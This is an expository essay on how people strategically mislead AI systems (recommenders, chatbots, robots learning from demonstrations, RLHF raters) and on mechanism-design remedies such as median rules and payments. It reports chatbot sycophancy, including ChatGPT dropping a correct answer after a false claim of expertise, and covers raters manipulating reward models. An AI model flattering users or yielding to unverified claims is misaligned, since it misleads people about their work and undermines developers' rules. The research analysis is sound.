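The number she actually watches is random. She has a 26% chance of watching at least one mainstream video and a 74% chance of watching no opera, so there is a 19% chance that her record contains only mainstream videos. If other minority users avoid mainstream videos, that record looks like a majority user's, and the recommender shows her sport. An empty record looks more like a minority user's, so the recommender shows her opera. If the later phase counts twice as much as the trial, being shown opera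 instead of sport is worth 1.8 to her. By watching mainstream videos, she therefore gains 0.30 during the trial but loses 0.35 afterwards. She should skip all of them, even though she likes nearly all of them and the recommender's goal is to make her happy.

Her strategy is closer to teaching than to bluffing, because it helps the recommender choose the right type of video, but it still harms other people in her group. Haupt and colleagues proved that, with two types of user, each member of a group that distorts its behaviour would do at least as well if the other members watched what they liked. The distortion makes the recommender predict that everyone in the group will fit a stereotype, which pressures each member to conform.

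The argument for honesty doesn't apply to her because she can communicate only through what she watches, which the recommender interprets by comparing her with other people. A separate channel, such as a "not interested" button, would help because she could enjoy a cat video and still ask for no more of them. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) lists using such buttons and ignoring liked content among the ways people already try to control their feeds. Haupt and colleagues also suggest that a recommender could commit to ignoring whether people watch mainstream videos. The minority user could then watch them freely, but the recommender would have less evidence about her and might make more mistakes.

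Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, looked at the same behaviour from the platform's side. If the platform's interests are close enough to the user's, strategic behaviour can help the platform by giving it cues it would otherwise miss. Strategic behaviour causes trouble when the platform uses the data to design a different algorithm, because people would have behaved differently under that one. Switching to a less obvious signal, such as viewing time, works only until users find out. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry recommend algorithms that give users no reason to strategise and guarantee them a minimum average payoff.

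Their model assumes that users know exactly how the algorithm works. But in the music experiment, people changed their behaviour because of what they had heard about an algorithm, even though it had no effect on the songs they were playing. Users could therefore keep misreporting their preferences after a platform adopts a better objective, because they haven't noticed the change or don't believe it.

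### Telling a chatbot that a friend wrote it

Chatbots tend to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy, which can give people a reason to lie about who wrote a text. Researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. They traced it partly to training on human judgements, because people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their own views. Both people and the models that predict their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

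This bias affects feedback on writing and ideas. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that many chatbots reliably give more positive feedback on things the user is invested in. *Syco-bench*, a set of tests for flattery, measures how much more a model favours an idea when the prompt attributes it to the user instead of someone else. Models differed substantially on each of its four tests, and a model's result on one was a poor predictor of its results on the others. A chatbot that rejects a user's false claims may therefore still overpraise her essay.

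*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tested a similar change of wording and found that models agreed with a mistaken opinion much more often when the prompt began "I believe" than when it began "They believe". The result concerns facts rather than the quality of a text, but it suggests that attributing something to another person can make a chatbot more candid.

Lying to a chatbot that flatters its user can help her when the flattery hides the difference between good and bad work. If the chatbot always added three points to her mark, she could subtract them and would have no need to lie. Suppose her draft is equally likely to deserve 4 or 7 out of 10. She loses 3 units of utility in time and effort if she revises it, and 10 if she sends out a draft that deserves a 4. If the chatbot raises any mark below 8 to 8 when she says the work is hers, she gets an 8 either way, and her best choice is to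 revise every draft, losing 3 each time. If it marks a friend's work honestly, she can say that a friend wrote the draft and revise only when it gets a 4, which reduces her average loss to 1.5.

Some people mislead chatbots to avoid or detect flattery. In an online discussion of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a programmer reported that Claude and Gemini point out faults more readily if the user says the code is "from some guy". Why Try AI's *How to reduce AI sycophancy* advises readers to present their work as someone else's. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, and found that some users had pretended to be a second person to check whether ChatGPT was flattering them. These reports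 don't show how common the practice is.

The lie can also replace one bias with another. In *Techniques for Overcoming Chat Psychosis Bias*, Understanding Data describes presenting his own plan as a friend's and getting a reply that was more critical of the plan and also protective of him, the user. A chatbot guarding the user against a friend's bad idea may judge the idea too harshly. It also can't take into account what the user has told it about her own goals. And if "a friend wrote this" came to mean "I wrote this", a sycophantic chatbot would flatter the friend too.

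Often she doesn't need to lie. She can paste the text without saying who wrote it, which works if the chatbot doesn't assume she did. One Reddit user quoted by Noshin and colleagues recommends asking neutral questions that don't hint at the preferred answer. By a rough keyword count, about 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions for reducing flattery. A user who tells the chatbot to be blunt is honestly reporting what she wants, and if the instruction works, she has no reason to pretend a friend wrote the text.

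Better alignment could remove this incentive almost entirely. If an assistant judged a text the same way whoever wrote it, she would gain nothing by hiding that she wrote it. AI companies have already made substantial changes to reduce sycophancy, according to a University of Cincinnati statement cited in TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026). But users differ in what they want. Noshin and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about flattery or related behaviour, slightly more than expressed serious concern, and some users valued the reassurance in times of distress. An assistant that adapts its tone to the user still has to learn what kind of feedback she wants, but she can tell it truthfully.

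### An assistant that also answers to its developer

A chatbot's developer may restrict some kinds of help to certain people, such as adults or members of a profession. The chatbot usually can't check who is typing, so it has to rely on what users say about themselves. Its two principals, the user and the developer, may want different things.

Suppose a tutoring assistant may give full solutions to teachers but only hints to students. Let $u$ be the user's payoff, $D$ the developer's, and $\lambda$ the weight the assistant gives to the developer. It maximises

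$$(1-\lambda)\,u + \lambda D.$$

The user and the developer both get 0 if the assistant gives only hints. Full solutions are worth 1 to any user. The developer gains 1 when a teacher gets them and loses 2 when a student does. If the assistant knows it is talking to a student, solutions have a total value of $1-3\lambda$, so it refuses to give them when $\lambda$ is above one third. A student who passes as a teacher gets the solutions and gains 1. The proof that honesty is optimal fails here because the action the assistant prefers when it knows the user is a student is no longer the one the student prefers.

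The student's lie also affects teachers. Suppose $\lambda$ is two thirds, so that helping a teacher adds 1 to the assistant's objective and helping a student subtracts 1. Out of every 100 people who ask for solutions, 20 are teachers and 80 are students. If fewer than 20 of the students claim to be teachers, the assistant does best to believe everyone who makes the claim. If more than 20 do, it does best to refuse them all, including the real teachers. One student's lie makes almost no difference to this balance, and if lying has no downside for the student, every student has a reason to do it.

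Chatbots vary in how much weight they give to such claims. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, a user's claimed expertise made no difference to how often models agreed with a mistaken opinion. In *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, Illingworth (2026) tried three false statements about climate change on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes pretending to be an expert. ChatGPT stopped correcting him after he claimed to be a scientist. He was testing whether the models would abandon a correct answer, not whether they would relax a developer's rule, but in both cases the model must weigh a claim that it can't check.

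Better alignment would help some people who currently have a reason to lie. For example, if an assistant is told to give solutions only to teachers, a parent who teaches her children at home may say she is a schoolteacher because she expects it to apply the rule literally. If the assistant understood the rule's purpose, she could tell the truth and still get the solutions.

It would not help the student, because the rule exists to deny her what she is asking for. An assistant that served only her would remove her reason to lie by giving her the solutions, but it would be ignoring the developer. If it serves both her and the developer, she has a reason to lie as long as the outcome depends on what she tells it. The developer could require proof of identity, which would reduce honest users' privacy, or treat everyone alike, which would either deny teachers the solutions or give them to students.

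## Several people demonstrating to one shared robot

The tutoring assistant had to weigh a user's preferences against its developer's, but only the user supplied evidence. When an assistant serves several people and learns from all of them, each can use her report to shift the result toward what she wants.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a garden that a robot will plant with vegetables and flowers. Each reports what share of the beds should hold vegetables, from 0 to 1. Ana wants 0.4 and Ben wants 0.8. Each person's loss is the square of the gap between the share they want and the share they get. The average of the two wishes gives the smallest total loss, so a robot that minimises total loss and treats their reports as true will plant the average of the two reports.

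| Ana reports | Ben reports | Robot plants | Ana's loss | Ben's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

If both are honest, the robot plants 0.6. Ben can raise this to 0.7 by reporting 1. Ana's best response is to report 0, which lowers it to 0.5. Neither can exaggerate any further, so reports of 0 and 1 form a Nash equilibrium. Ana does better there than if both were honest, and Ben does worse. Ben can't fix this by returning to honesty alone, because the robot would then plant 0.4.

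The robot maximises the sum of the two people's payoffs, but each person cares only about their own. Working out their strategies wouldn't help the robot much, because reports of 0 and 1 reveal only that one person wants at most half the beds to hold vegetables and the other wants at least half.

Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, analysed this averaging game for groups of any size. In equilibrium, everyone who wants more than the outcome reports 1, everyone who wants less reports 0, and at most one person reports something in between. With $n$ people of equal weight, the outcome is the median of their $n$ true wishes and the fractions $1/n, 2/n, \dots, (n-1)/n$. For Ana and Ben, that is the median of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. In a large population whose average wish is 0.5, exaggeration can move the outcome by up to about 0.2. Renault and Trannoy point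 to a French training tax that worked like a weighted average, because each firm chose which colleges received its payment. A firm typically gave its whole payment to one college, as the model predicts.

People quickly learn to exaggerate. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, had 60 people in groups of five divide a budget between three projects by averaging their proposals. Only 5.7% of the proposals were sincere. When participants knew nothing about what the others wanted, the sincere share fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023), in *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*, found that people kept exaggerating even when the most extreme reports were discarded before averaging, unless the rule discarded nearly all the reports.

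### From reports to demonstrations

*Multi-principal assistance games* extend the assistance game to a robot with several principals. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, concentrate on a version in which people first demonstrate a task and the robot then performs it. Each of $N$ people has a private reward function $R_i$ and gives one demonstration $\tau_i$, a sequence of states and actions. The robot follows some rule $g$ that turns all the demonstrations into its own behaviour, possibly with an element of chance. It aims to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards, while person $i$ chooses her demonstration to maximise

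$$\mathbb{E}\,R_i\big(g(\tau_i, \tau_{-i})\big),$$

where $\tau_{-i}$ stands for the other people's demonstrations. With one person, these two aims coincide. With several, the game is no longer fully cooperative.

Many training methods don't account for this conflict. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the common practice of treating conflicting judgements as noisy observations of a shared truth. This can work if people want nearly the same thing. Fickinger and colleagues cite an earlier result that a standard learning method recovers a good policy when the demonstrators' rewards are random variations on a single reward. But that result assumes everyone demonstrates honestly.

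### Gibbard's theorem

A more ingenious rule for combining demonstrations might seem able to remove the incentive to exaggerate. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that very few rules can. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, calls a procedure *straightforward* if every player, whatever she wants, has a strategy that is best regardless of what the others do. He showed that any straightforward procedure with finitely many options and strategies is a lottery over two types of rule:

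- A *unilateral* rule lets only one person influence the outcome.
- A *duple* rule restricts the outcome to two fixed options.

Fickinger and colleagues apply this to robots by treating each demonstration as a vote. A task with finitely many states, actions and steps has finitely many possible trajectories, so the theorem covers any rule that sets the robot's trajectory based on the ones people demonstrate. It applies to demonstrations that are the best choice for a range of preferences, rather than for only one exact set of values.

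Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) had already given simple examples of such rules for ranked ballots. In one, an official draws a ballot at random and adopts its first choice. A robot could similarly draw one demonstration at random and copy it. Each person should then show what she wants, because the robot will copy her demonstration if it draws it. In another, the official draws two options at random and uses the ballots to choose between them by majority, which is strategyproof as before. The official could also toss a coin to decide which of these schemes to use.

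Such rules can produce a larger total loss than a rule that leads people to exaggerate. If the garden robot copies either Ana or Ben at random, one of them gets exactly what they want and the other loses 0.16. When both exaggerate to a robot that averages, their total loss is only 0.10. Gibbard considered any mixture of unilateral and duple rules "grossly defective" as a way to make community decisions. He also proved that, with three or more options, any strategyproof ranked-ballot scheme that never chooses an option everyone ranks below another must pick a dictator, possibly at random.

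Economists have found exceptions by restricting the preferences people can have, as median rules do, or by charging people money. Fickinger and colleagues use neither approach because rewards in real tasks can have many peaks and their robot takes no payments.

### How to fake a demonstration

A rule that is open to manipulation might still be safe in practice if working out a useful lie is too difficult for anyone to try. Fickinger and colleagues show that this difficulty does little to protect *feature matching*, a widely used way of learning from demonstrations.

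A feature-matching robot describes a route by its feature counts $\phi(\tau)$, such as the number of red and blue tiles it crosses. It assumes that everyone gives each feature a fixed weight, and that people are more likely to take a route the higher its weighted total. It then looks for the single set of weights that makes the pooled demonstrations most likely. At that solution, the feature counts that the robot's model predicts equal the average of the counts in the demonstrations:

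$$\mathbb{E}[\phi] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(\tau_i).$$

So this robot also works with an average. If person $i$ wants it to match $\phi^*$, the counts of her own ideal route, she should aim for a demonstration with counts

$$N\phi^* - \sum_{j\neq i}\phi(\tau_j).$$

Suppose Ben's ideal route crosses six red tiles and three blue ones, while Ana demonstrates a route with two red and six blue. If Ben demonstrates his ideal route, the average is 4 red and 4.5 blue. To make the average match his ideal, he would have to cross ten red tiles and no blue ones. If no such route exists, he looks for the one with the smallest sum of squared differences from those counts. That sum is 25 for his honest route but 9 for a route with seven red tiles and no blue ones, and if he demonstrates the second route, he acts as if he didn't care about blue tiles at all.

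Ben can find the closest route by solving a least-squares problem, without checking every route. The variables are the probabilities of being on each tile and making each move at each step. The feature counts are linear in these probabilities, and so are the constraints that stop him from jumping across the grid. Standard algorithms solve such problems in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the grid.

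But matching feature counts is only a proxy for what Ben wants. Suppose a red tile is worth 1 to him and a blue tile 0.5. If the robot reproduced the average counts, Ben's lie would reduce his payoff from 6.25 to 6. A person whose payoff is a weighted sum of the counts can never gain by misleading such a robot, because her demonstration contributes most to her payoff when it is her best route. On average, this robot does the same as one that picks one demonstration at random. She can gain by lying when the robot uses the inferred weights to choose the best single route, because a small change in the weights may then switch it to a different one.

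The robot in the paper's experiment chose the best route for the reward it inferred. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) describe the set-up in an earlier version with the same main title. Two simulated people each demonstrated a 40-step route on a five-by-six grid with three features. One person valued the first feature at 0.9, the second at 1 and the third at 0. When the other person wanted only the first feature, this person did best by demonstrating honestly. When the other wanted only the third, a solver found, in very little computing time, a false demonstration that served this person better than an honest one. Both versions show that the best demonstration can depend on who else is teaching the robot, though the earlier one describes the solver's answers as approximate.

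### Making demonstrations matter

The robot's later behaviour is often not the only thing at stake in a demonstration. Someone who shows a robot how to plant a garden by planting her own plot has to live with the result. Fickinger and colleagues add this to the model with a weight $\beta$ on the demonstrator's own work, so that she maximises

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\,R_i\big(g(\tau_i,\tau_{-i})\big).$$

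They call a procedure *collegial* if people earn a large enough part of their rewards through their own actions.

Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$. If a person gives a demonstration that isn't her best, she loses at least one point of her own reward, which she weights by $\beta$. She can gain at most $M$ by changing what the robot does. If $\beta > M$, she loses more by lying than she could gain, whatever rule the robot uses. Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply here because people now care about their demonstrations as well as the robot's behaviour.

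The argument works as it stands if $M$ is the maximum reward for the whole task. But Fickinger and colleagues define $M$ as the maximum for one step, and a robot that acts for $T$ steps could affect someone's reward by up to $TM$. The same reasoning then requires $\beta > TM$. With rewards of up to 10 per step, the weight $\beta$ would have to exceed 10 for a one-step task and 400 for a 40-step task.

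If rewards need not be whole numbers, their condition becomes $\beta > M/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and a lower one. The condition is hard to meet when someone has a close second choice, because she loses very little by pretending to prefer it. In the garden, no finite $\beta$ is enough to stop people exaggerating. Suppose Ana and Ben each plant a plot of their own, which matters as much to them as the shared garden (so $\beta = 1$), and the robot learns by watching. In equilibrium Ana plants 0.3 and Ben 0.9, so each exaggerates by 0.1. For any $\beta$ of at least 0.5, the exaggeration is $0.1/\beta$, which shrinks as $\beta$ grows but never reaches zero. The robot still plants 0.6, because the exaggerations cancel as long as both people give their own plots the same weight. The only harm left is that each person's own plot is slightly worse.

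Even when the weight is too small to guarantee honesty, it can make lying much less common. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people who choose between three options by plurality vote, with ties broken at random. Each person's utilities for the options add up to 1. A voter has reason to misreport only when the other two vote for different options and neither is her favourite. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. If she switches to her second choice, it wins outright, so she gains whenever that option is worth more than 1/3. That is the case for one third of all possible utilities.

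Now suppose she also receives the option she votes for, with $\beta = 1$. If the options are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to her, honesty gives her 0.5 from her own choice and 0.33 from the tie, or 0.83 in total. Switching to the second option gives her 0.4 twice, or 0.8, so she stays honest. The share of utilities for which misreporting can benefit her falls to one ninth. The same geometry gives a share of $1/(3+6\beta)$ for any $\beta$. The earlier version gives one ninth as the share for which demonstrating removes the incentive to lie, but the calculation gives two ninths.

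In the grid experiment, the strategic demonstrator became honest once $\beta$ exceeded 100, and the sum of the two people's payoffs then rose significantly. This $\beta$ is on a different scale from the one in the theorem, because the program that found the false demonstrations weighed the demonstrator's reward against a squared difference in feature counts. The threshold therefore doesn't mean that people must care a hundred times as much about their own work as about the robot's.

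### Taking turns at the controls

The earlier version shows where such a weight might come from. It models people who take turns operating a robot that can choose between several options, each with a fixed payoff for each person. This is a *bandit* problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. The robot sees which option a person picks but not how much she enjoys it. After everyone has had $T$ turns, it treats each person's most frequent choice as her vote and picks the option with the most votes.

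To fake a vote, someone has to spend about half her $T$ turns on options she doesn't like best. If each of those turns lowers her payoff by at least $\varepsilon$, and the robot's choice can be worth at most $C$ to her, honesty is her best strategy once $T > 2C/\varepsilon$. With payoffs of up to 1 and a gap of 0.1 between her best and second-best options, that means more than 20 turns if the robot acts only once. More turns strengthen the incentive to be honest, but they also delay when the robot starts serving the whole group. If the robot then acts many times, people care less about their own turns relative to the robot's actions.

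The robot would still not learn enough if everyone demonstrated honestly. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot carry out an option only the first time each person picks it. If people prefer to have good things sooner, they will work through the options from best to worst, revealing their whole ranking. An option gets one point for each person who picks it first, half a point for each who picks it second, and so on. The robot then makes its final choice at random, ignoring the points about half the time and otherwise giving options with more points a better chance.

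They proved that, with $M$ options, the highest possible total payoff is at most a constant times $\sqrt{M\log M}$ times what this procedure earns on average. In the small example, the procedure picks the middle option only 30% of the time and earns an average of 0.66, slightly less than the 0.67 from choosing entirely at random. A ranking shows that both people put the middle option second, but not that they like it almost as much as their favourites.

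### How often a lie costs anything

People can fake much of the evidence that AI systems learn from, such as likes, star ratings and stated preferences, with almost no downside to themselves. Misleading a robot by changing how they drive or do a job has a bigger downside, because they live with the results whether or not a robot is learning.

Even then, the robot may act for much longer than the demonstrator did. If a driver demonstrates for one week and a shared system then spends a year driving for her, the weight on her own driving is about 1/52. In the three-person vote, that weight lowers the share of utilities for which misreporting can benefit the person misreporting from 33% to 32%. A system that relearned every week from the previous week's driving would raise the weight to 1 and lower the share to 11%, though it would have less data to learn from.

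A small penalty for lying reduces exaggeration more in a large group. In the garden game with $N$ people, each person exaggerates by the gap between her wish and the outcome, divided by $N\beta$, as long as no report reaches 0 or 1. With a thousand people and a weight $\beta$ of 1/52, the exaggeration is only about 5% of that gap, because one person's report hardly moves the average while the penalty to her own plot stays the same. If there is no penalty for lying, she still does best to report 0 or 1, however large the group.

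The model also assumes that a person wants the same thing from her own work as from the robot's. A driver might like to drive fast herself but want everyone else's cars to go slowly. Her honest driving would then mislead a system that drives other people's cars, and she might slow down to influence it.

Designers can sometimes make deception costly when it otherwise wouldn't be. In some economics experiments, participants choose between sums of money and a lottery, and the experimenter pays them according to one of their choices. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) adapts this idea to algorithms that learn one person's preferences through a series of questions, and bases the payment on the answer to the last question. This can make answering truthfully the person's only best strategy, but the number of questions needed for the strongest guarantee may grow exponentially with the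 number of preference parameters.

Fickinger and colleagues see Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, as an example of what happens when people lose nothing by exaggerating. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments by sending it many extreme messages. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages would have harmed the people who sent them. In a statement quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. PCWorld reported that many people suspected users had asked the bot to "repeat after me". If so, the failure had as much to do with a badly designed feature as with how Tay combined its users' preferences.

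Few studies seem to follow up directly on strategic demonstrators, but researchers have studied the same problem for people who rate a model's answers. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single strategic rater can be enough to leave the trained model substantially misaligned. Raters usually have even less at stake in their reports than demonstrators, since they don't have to carry out the behaviour they recommend.

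## Raters and colleagues who share one language model

Language models learn partly from people who compare pairs of answers and say which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these comparisons train a reward model, a program that scores answers. Further training makes the language model more likely to give answers with high scores. Usually many raters help train the same model, and they may want different things from it.

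Researchers usually assume that a rater who values answer $a$ at $r(a)$ and answer $b$ at $r(b)$ picks $a$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}.$$

If a rater values one answer 1 point more than another, she picks it 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3 points she picks it 95% of the time. A single choice doesn't show how strongly she prefers an answer, so the training method infers this from how consistently she chooses it.

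The usual practice is to pool all raters' comparisons without tracking who made them. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this can work like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how many head-to-head comparisons they win, and it can give raters a reason to misreport. Suppose five raters each compare a brief answer, a thorough answer and an off-topic one. Three prefer the thorough answer, two prefer the brief one, and all five rank the off-topic one last. The thorough answer wins eight comparisons and the brief one seven. If the two raters who prefer the brief answer falsely report that the off-topic answer beats the thorough one, the thorough answer drops to six wins and the brief one comes first with seven.

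### One rater against ten

Some newer methods keep each rater's comparisons separate, estimate her preferences from them, and look for the model with the highest average payoff. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that raters can manipulate these methods too. They assume that a rater's payoff is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that only she knows her weights.

Suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. The model can learn a balanced style, which scores 0.5 on both features, or a dry style, which scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth.

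| | Balanced style | Dry style |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to the rater who wants detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Payoff to the rater who wants warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Apparent total if the first rater claims to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first rater gets the dry style by answering as if her weight on warmth were −1. She is actually indifferent to warmth, so if two answers differed only by one point of warmth, she would honestly choose each half the time. When she lies, she picks the warmer one only 27% of the time. A similar lie also works against a method that maximises the payoff of the worst-off rater.

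A rater can do far more damage by claiming to care intensely about something that matters to nobody. Suppose ten raters value accuracy with a weight of 1 each, and an eleventh wants the model to mention her employer, also with a weight of 1. An accurate style scores 0.99 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. A rhyming style scores 0 on accuracy, 0.1 on mentioning the employer and 0.995 on rhyme. If everyone is honest, the accurate style has a total of 9.9 and the rhyming style 0.1. But if the eleventh rater answers as if she cared only about rhyme, with a weight of 10, the rhyming style appears to be worth 9.95. The model therefore learns to rhyme, and the true total falls from 9.9 to 0.1.

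This lie works only if she can claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's, which she does by choosing the rhyming answer almost every time. The lie would fail if the method scaled every rater's weights to the same overall size. But scaling would not stop the rater who wants detail, because her false weights would still put the dry style ahead, by 0.53 to 0.5.

### The price of guaranteed honesty

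Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with $k$ raters achieves at most $1/k$ of the best available total payoff, however much data it has.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes a possible answer with its own feature, and each voter becomes a rater whose weights rank the answers in the same order as her ballot. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule. By Gibbard's theorem, such a rule must follow one voter, choose between two fixed candidates, or pick at random among rules of these two kinds.

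Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others. All ten share a second choice, which is worth 0.99 to each and 9.9 in total. Choosing any one rater's favourite gives a total of only about 1. A rule that chooses between two fixed answers does well only if one of them is the shared second choice. With enough possible answers, there is always a case in which the shared second choice is very unlikely to be one of the two.

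If no payoff is negative, choosing one rater at random and giving her her favourite outcome does at least as well as the bound. Each rater has a $1/k$ chance of being chosen, so the expected total is at least $1/k$ of the best possible total.

### Why a median resists exaggeration

Better rules exist when people's preferences have a simpler structure. Suppose three raters want the model's formality to be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each wants it as close to her own figure as possible.

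| Reports | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 (honest) | 0.47 | 0.4 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 1 | 0.53 | 0.4 |
| 0, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

The third rater can raise the average by reporting 1, but the median stays at 0.4. She can move the median only by reporting less than 0.4, which takes it further from what she wants. The first rater wants a lower median but can only raise it, and the middle rater already has what she wants.

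If each person's loss is the square of her distance from the outcome, the total loss is 0.187 at the honest average and 0.2 at the median. But raters have a reason to exaggerate when their reports are averaged. In equilibrium they report 0, 0.2 and 1, which average to 0.4. With these numbers, the median of their honest reports is also 0.4, and using it doesn't require anyone to guess what the others will report.

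### The pessimistic median, step by step

A language model's answers have many features, and comparisons give only noisy evidence about what raters want. Kleine Buening and colleagues designed an algorithm for this setting, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates):

1. For each rater, find the weights that make her own comparisons most likely.
2. Put a margin of error around those weights, which narrows as she makes more comparisons.
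3. Take the median of the raters' weights for each feature. Repeat this for every combination of weights within the margins, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each model that training could produce by its payoff under the least favourable medians in the set.
5. Choose the model with the highest score.

The algorithm takes medians of weights, whereas the formality example used the median of people's ideal levels. It relies on the assumption that training can raise or lower each feature independently, so the possible combinations form a box. The best model then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight, and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. With an odd number of raters, this amounts to a majority vote on whether to maximise or minimise each feature. Exaggerating a weight doesn't change its sign, so it doesn't affect the vote,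 and reversing the sign can only move the vote away from what the rater wants.

The box assumption rules out the election example, where making one answer more likely makes the others less likely. It is a strong assumption because many features of a text trade off against each other. Suppose three raters give detail and warmth weights of (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.2). The model can have either a detailed style, which scores 0.9 on detail and 0.4 on warmth, or an even style, which scores 0.7 on both. The median weights are 1 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, so the detailed style wins with a total of 1.1 to 1.05. The first rater prefers the even style, and she can get it by reporting a weight of 0.5 for detail. Both medians are then 0.5, and the even style wins by 0.7 to 0.65.

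Even with a box, honesty is only approximately the best strategy, because an estimation error can flip the sign of a median. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, a rater can gain at most about

$$C\,\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$$

by misreporting. Here $C$ is a constant, and $\kappa$ is larger when her comparisons say little about some of the models that could result. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain.

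A second bound limits how far the chosen model falls short of the best average payoff. Ignoring logarithms, the shortfall is at most

$$C_1\sqrt{d/k} + C_2\,k\sqrt{d/n},$$

where $C_2$ depends on how well the comparisons cover the best model. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as more raters take part. The second comes from estimating each rater's weights, and it grows with the number of raters. Doubling the number of raters without increasing this term requires four times as many comparisons from each of them. The bound still holds if raters exaggerate without reversing any signs, since that only makes the signs easier to detect.

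The first term also depends on how opinions are distributed. The proof assumes that the median of many raters' weights is close to their mean, which holds for symmetric distributions but can fail for lopsided ones. Suppose 70% of people mildly dislike long answers, with a weight of −0.1, and 30% strongly like them, with a weight of 0.9. The mean is +0.2, but the median stays at −0.1 however many raters take part. The algorithm would choose short answers even though long ones have a higher total payoff.

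### Voting on each choice

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) later reached a more favourable conclusion about ordinary RLHF in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They considered a model whose every decision is a choice between two answers, and proved that it is strategyproof to settle each choice by a vote among the raters or by following the preference of a rater drawn at random. With a random draw, for example, the model would give an answer preferred by three of five raters 60% of the time. A rater who lies about that choice only raises the chance of the answer she likes less.

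Pooled RLHF comes close to this. If the model faces the same mix of choices in use as in training, it gives each person the same average payoff as a system that picks a rater at random for each choice and copies that rater's answer. When raters always pick the answer they prefer, this is one of the strategyproof rules. Raters who sometimes waver can still gain by acting more decisive than they feel.

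The result doesn't cover the two raters who claimed to prefer an off-topic answer to a thorough one. Their lie worked because the model then chose among all three answers. If it had faced only the pairs they judged, the lie would have brought them more off-topic answers and no benefit. A chatbot can give countless answers, so its raters may have reasons to lie that an analysis of two-way choices leaves out.

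Drawing raters at random can give much worse overall results when a few people care strongly about something that most people mildly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in four sets of real judgements about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The random draw lost only a limited part of the best possible total, but some of the 2,387 people who had judged chatbot answers would have done better with a model that chose at random. These calculations assume the recorded judgements are honest, so they estimate how much a strategyproof rule would lose but not how often people lie.

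### Charging raters, or trusting the accurate ones

A different remedy is to charge people for the effect of their reports on others. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) develops such a payment scheme for groups that train a model together. Without the payments, a group can usually gain by pretending to like some answers less than it does.

The two raters who disagree about warmth show how a charge works. The rater who wants warmth would get 0.5 if the model served only her. The other rater pays for whatever her own report takes away from that 0.5. If this second rater is honest, the model learns the balanced style and she pays nothing. If she lies, the model learns the dry style, which is worth 0.25 more to her, but she pays 0.5.

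Hao and Duan (2024) object in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* that billing would be complicated, and Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider payments impractical in many settings. Raters usually expect to be paid, and few would accept a job where they could be fined for an opinion. Charges also measure preferences in money, which gives more influence to people who can afford to pay.

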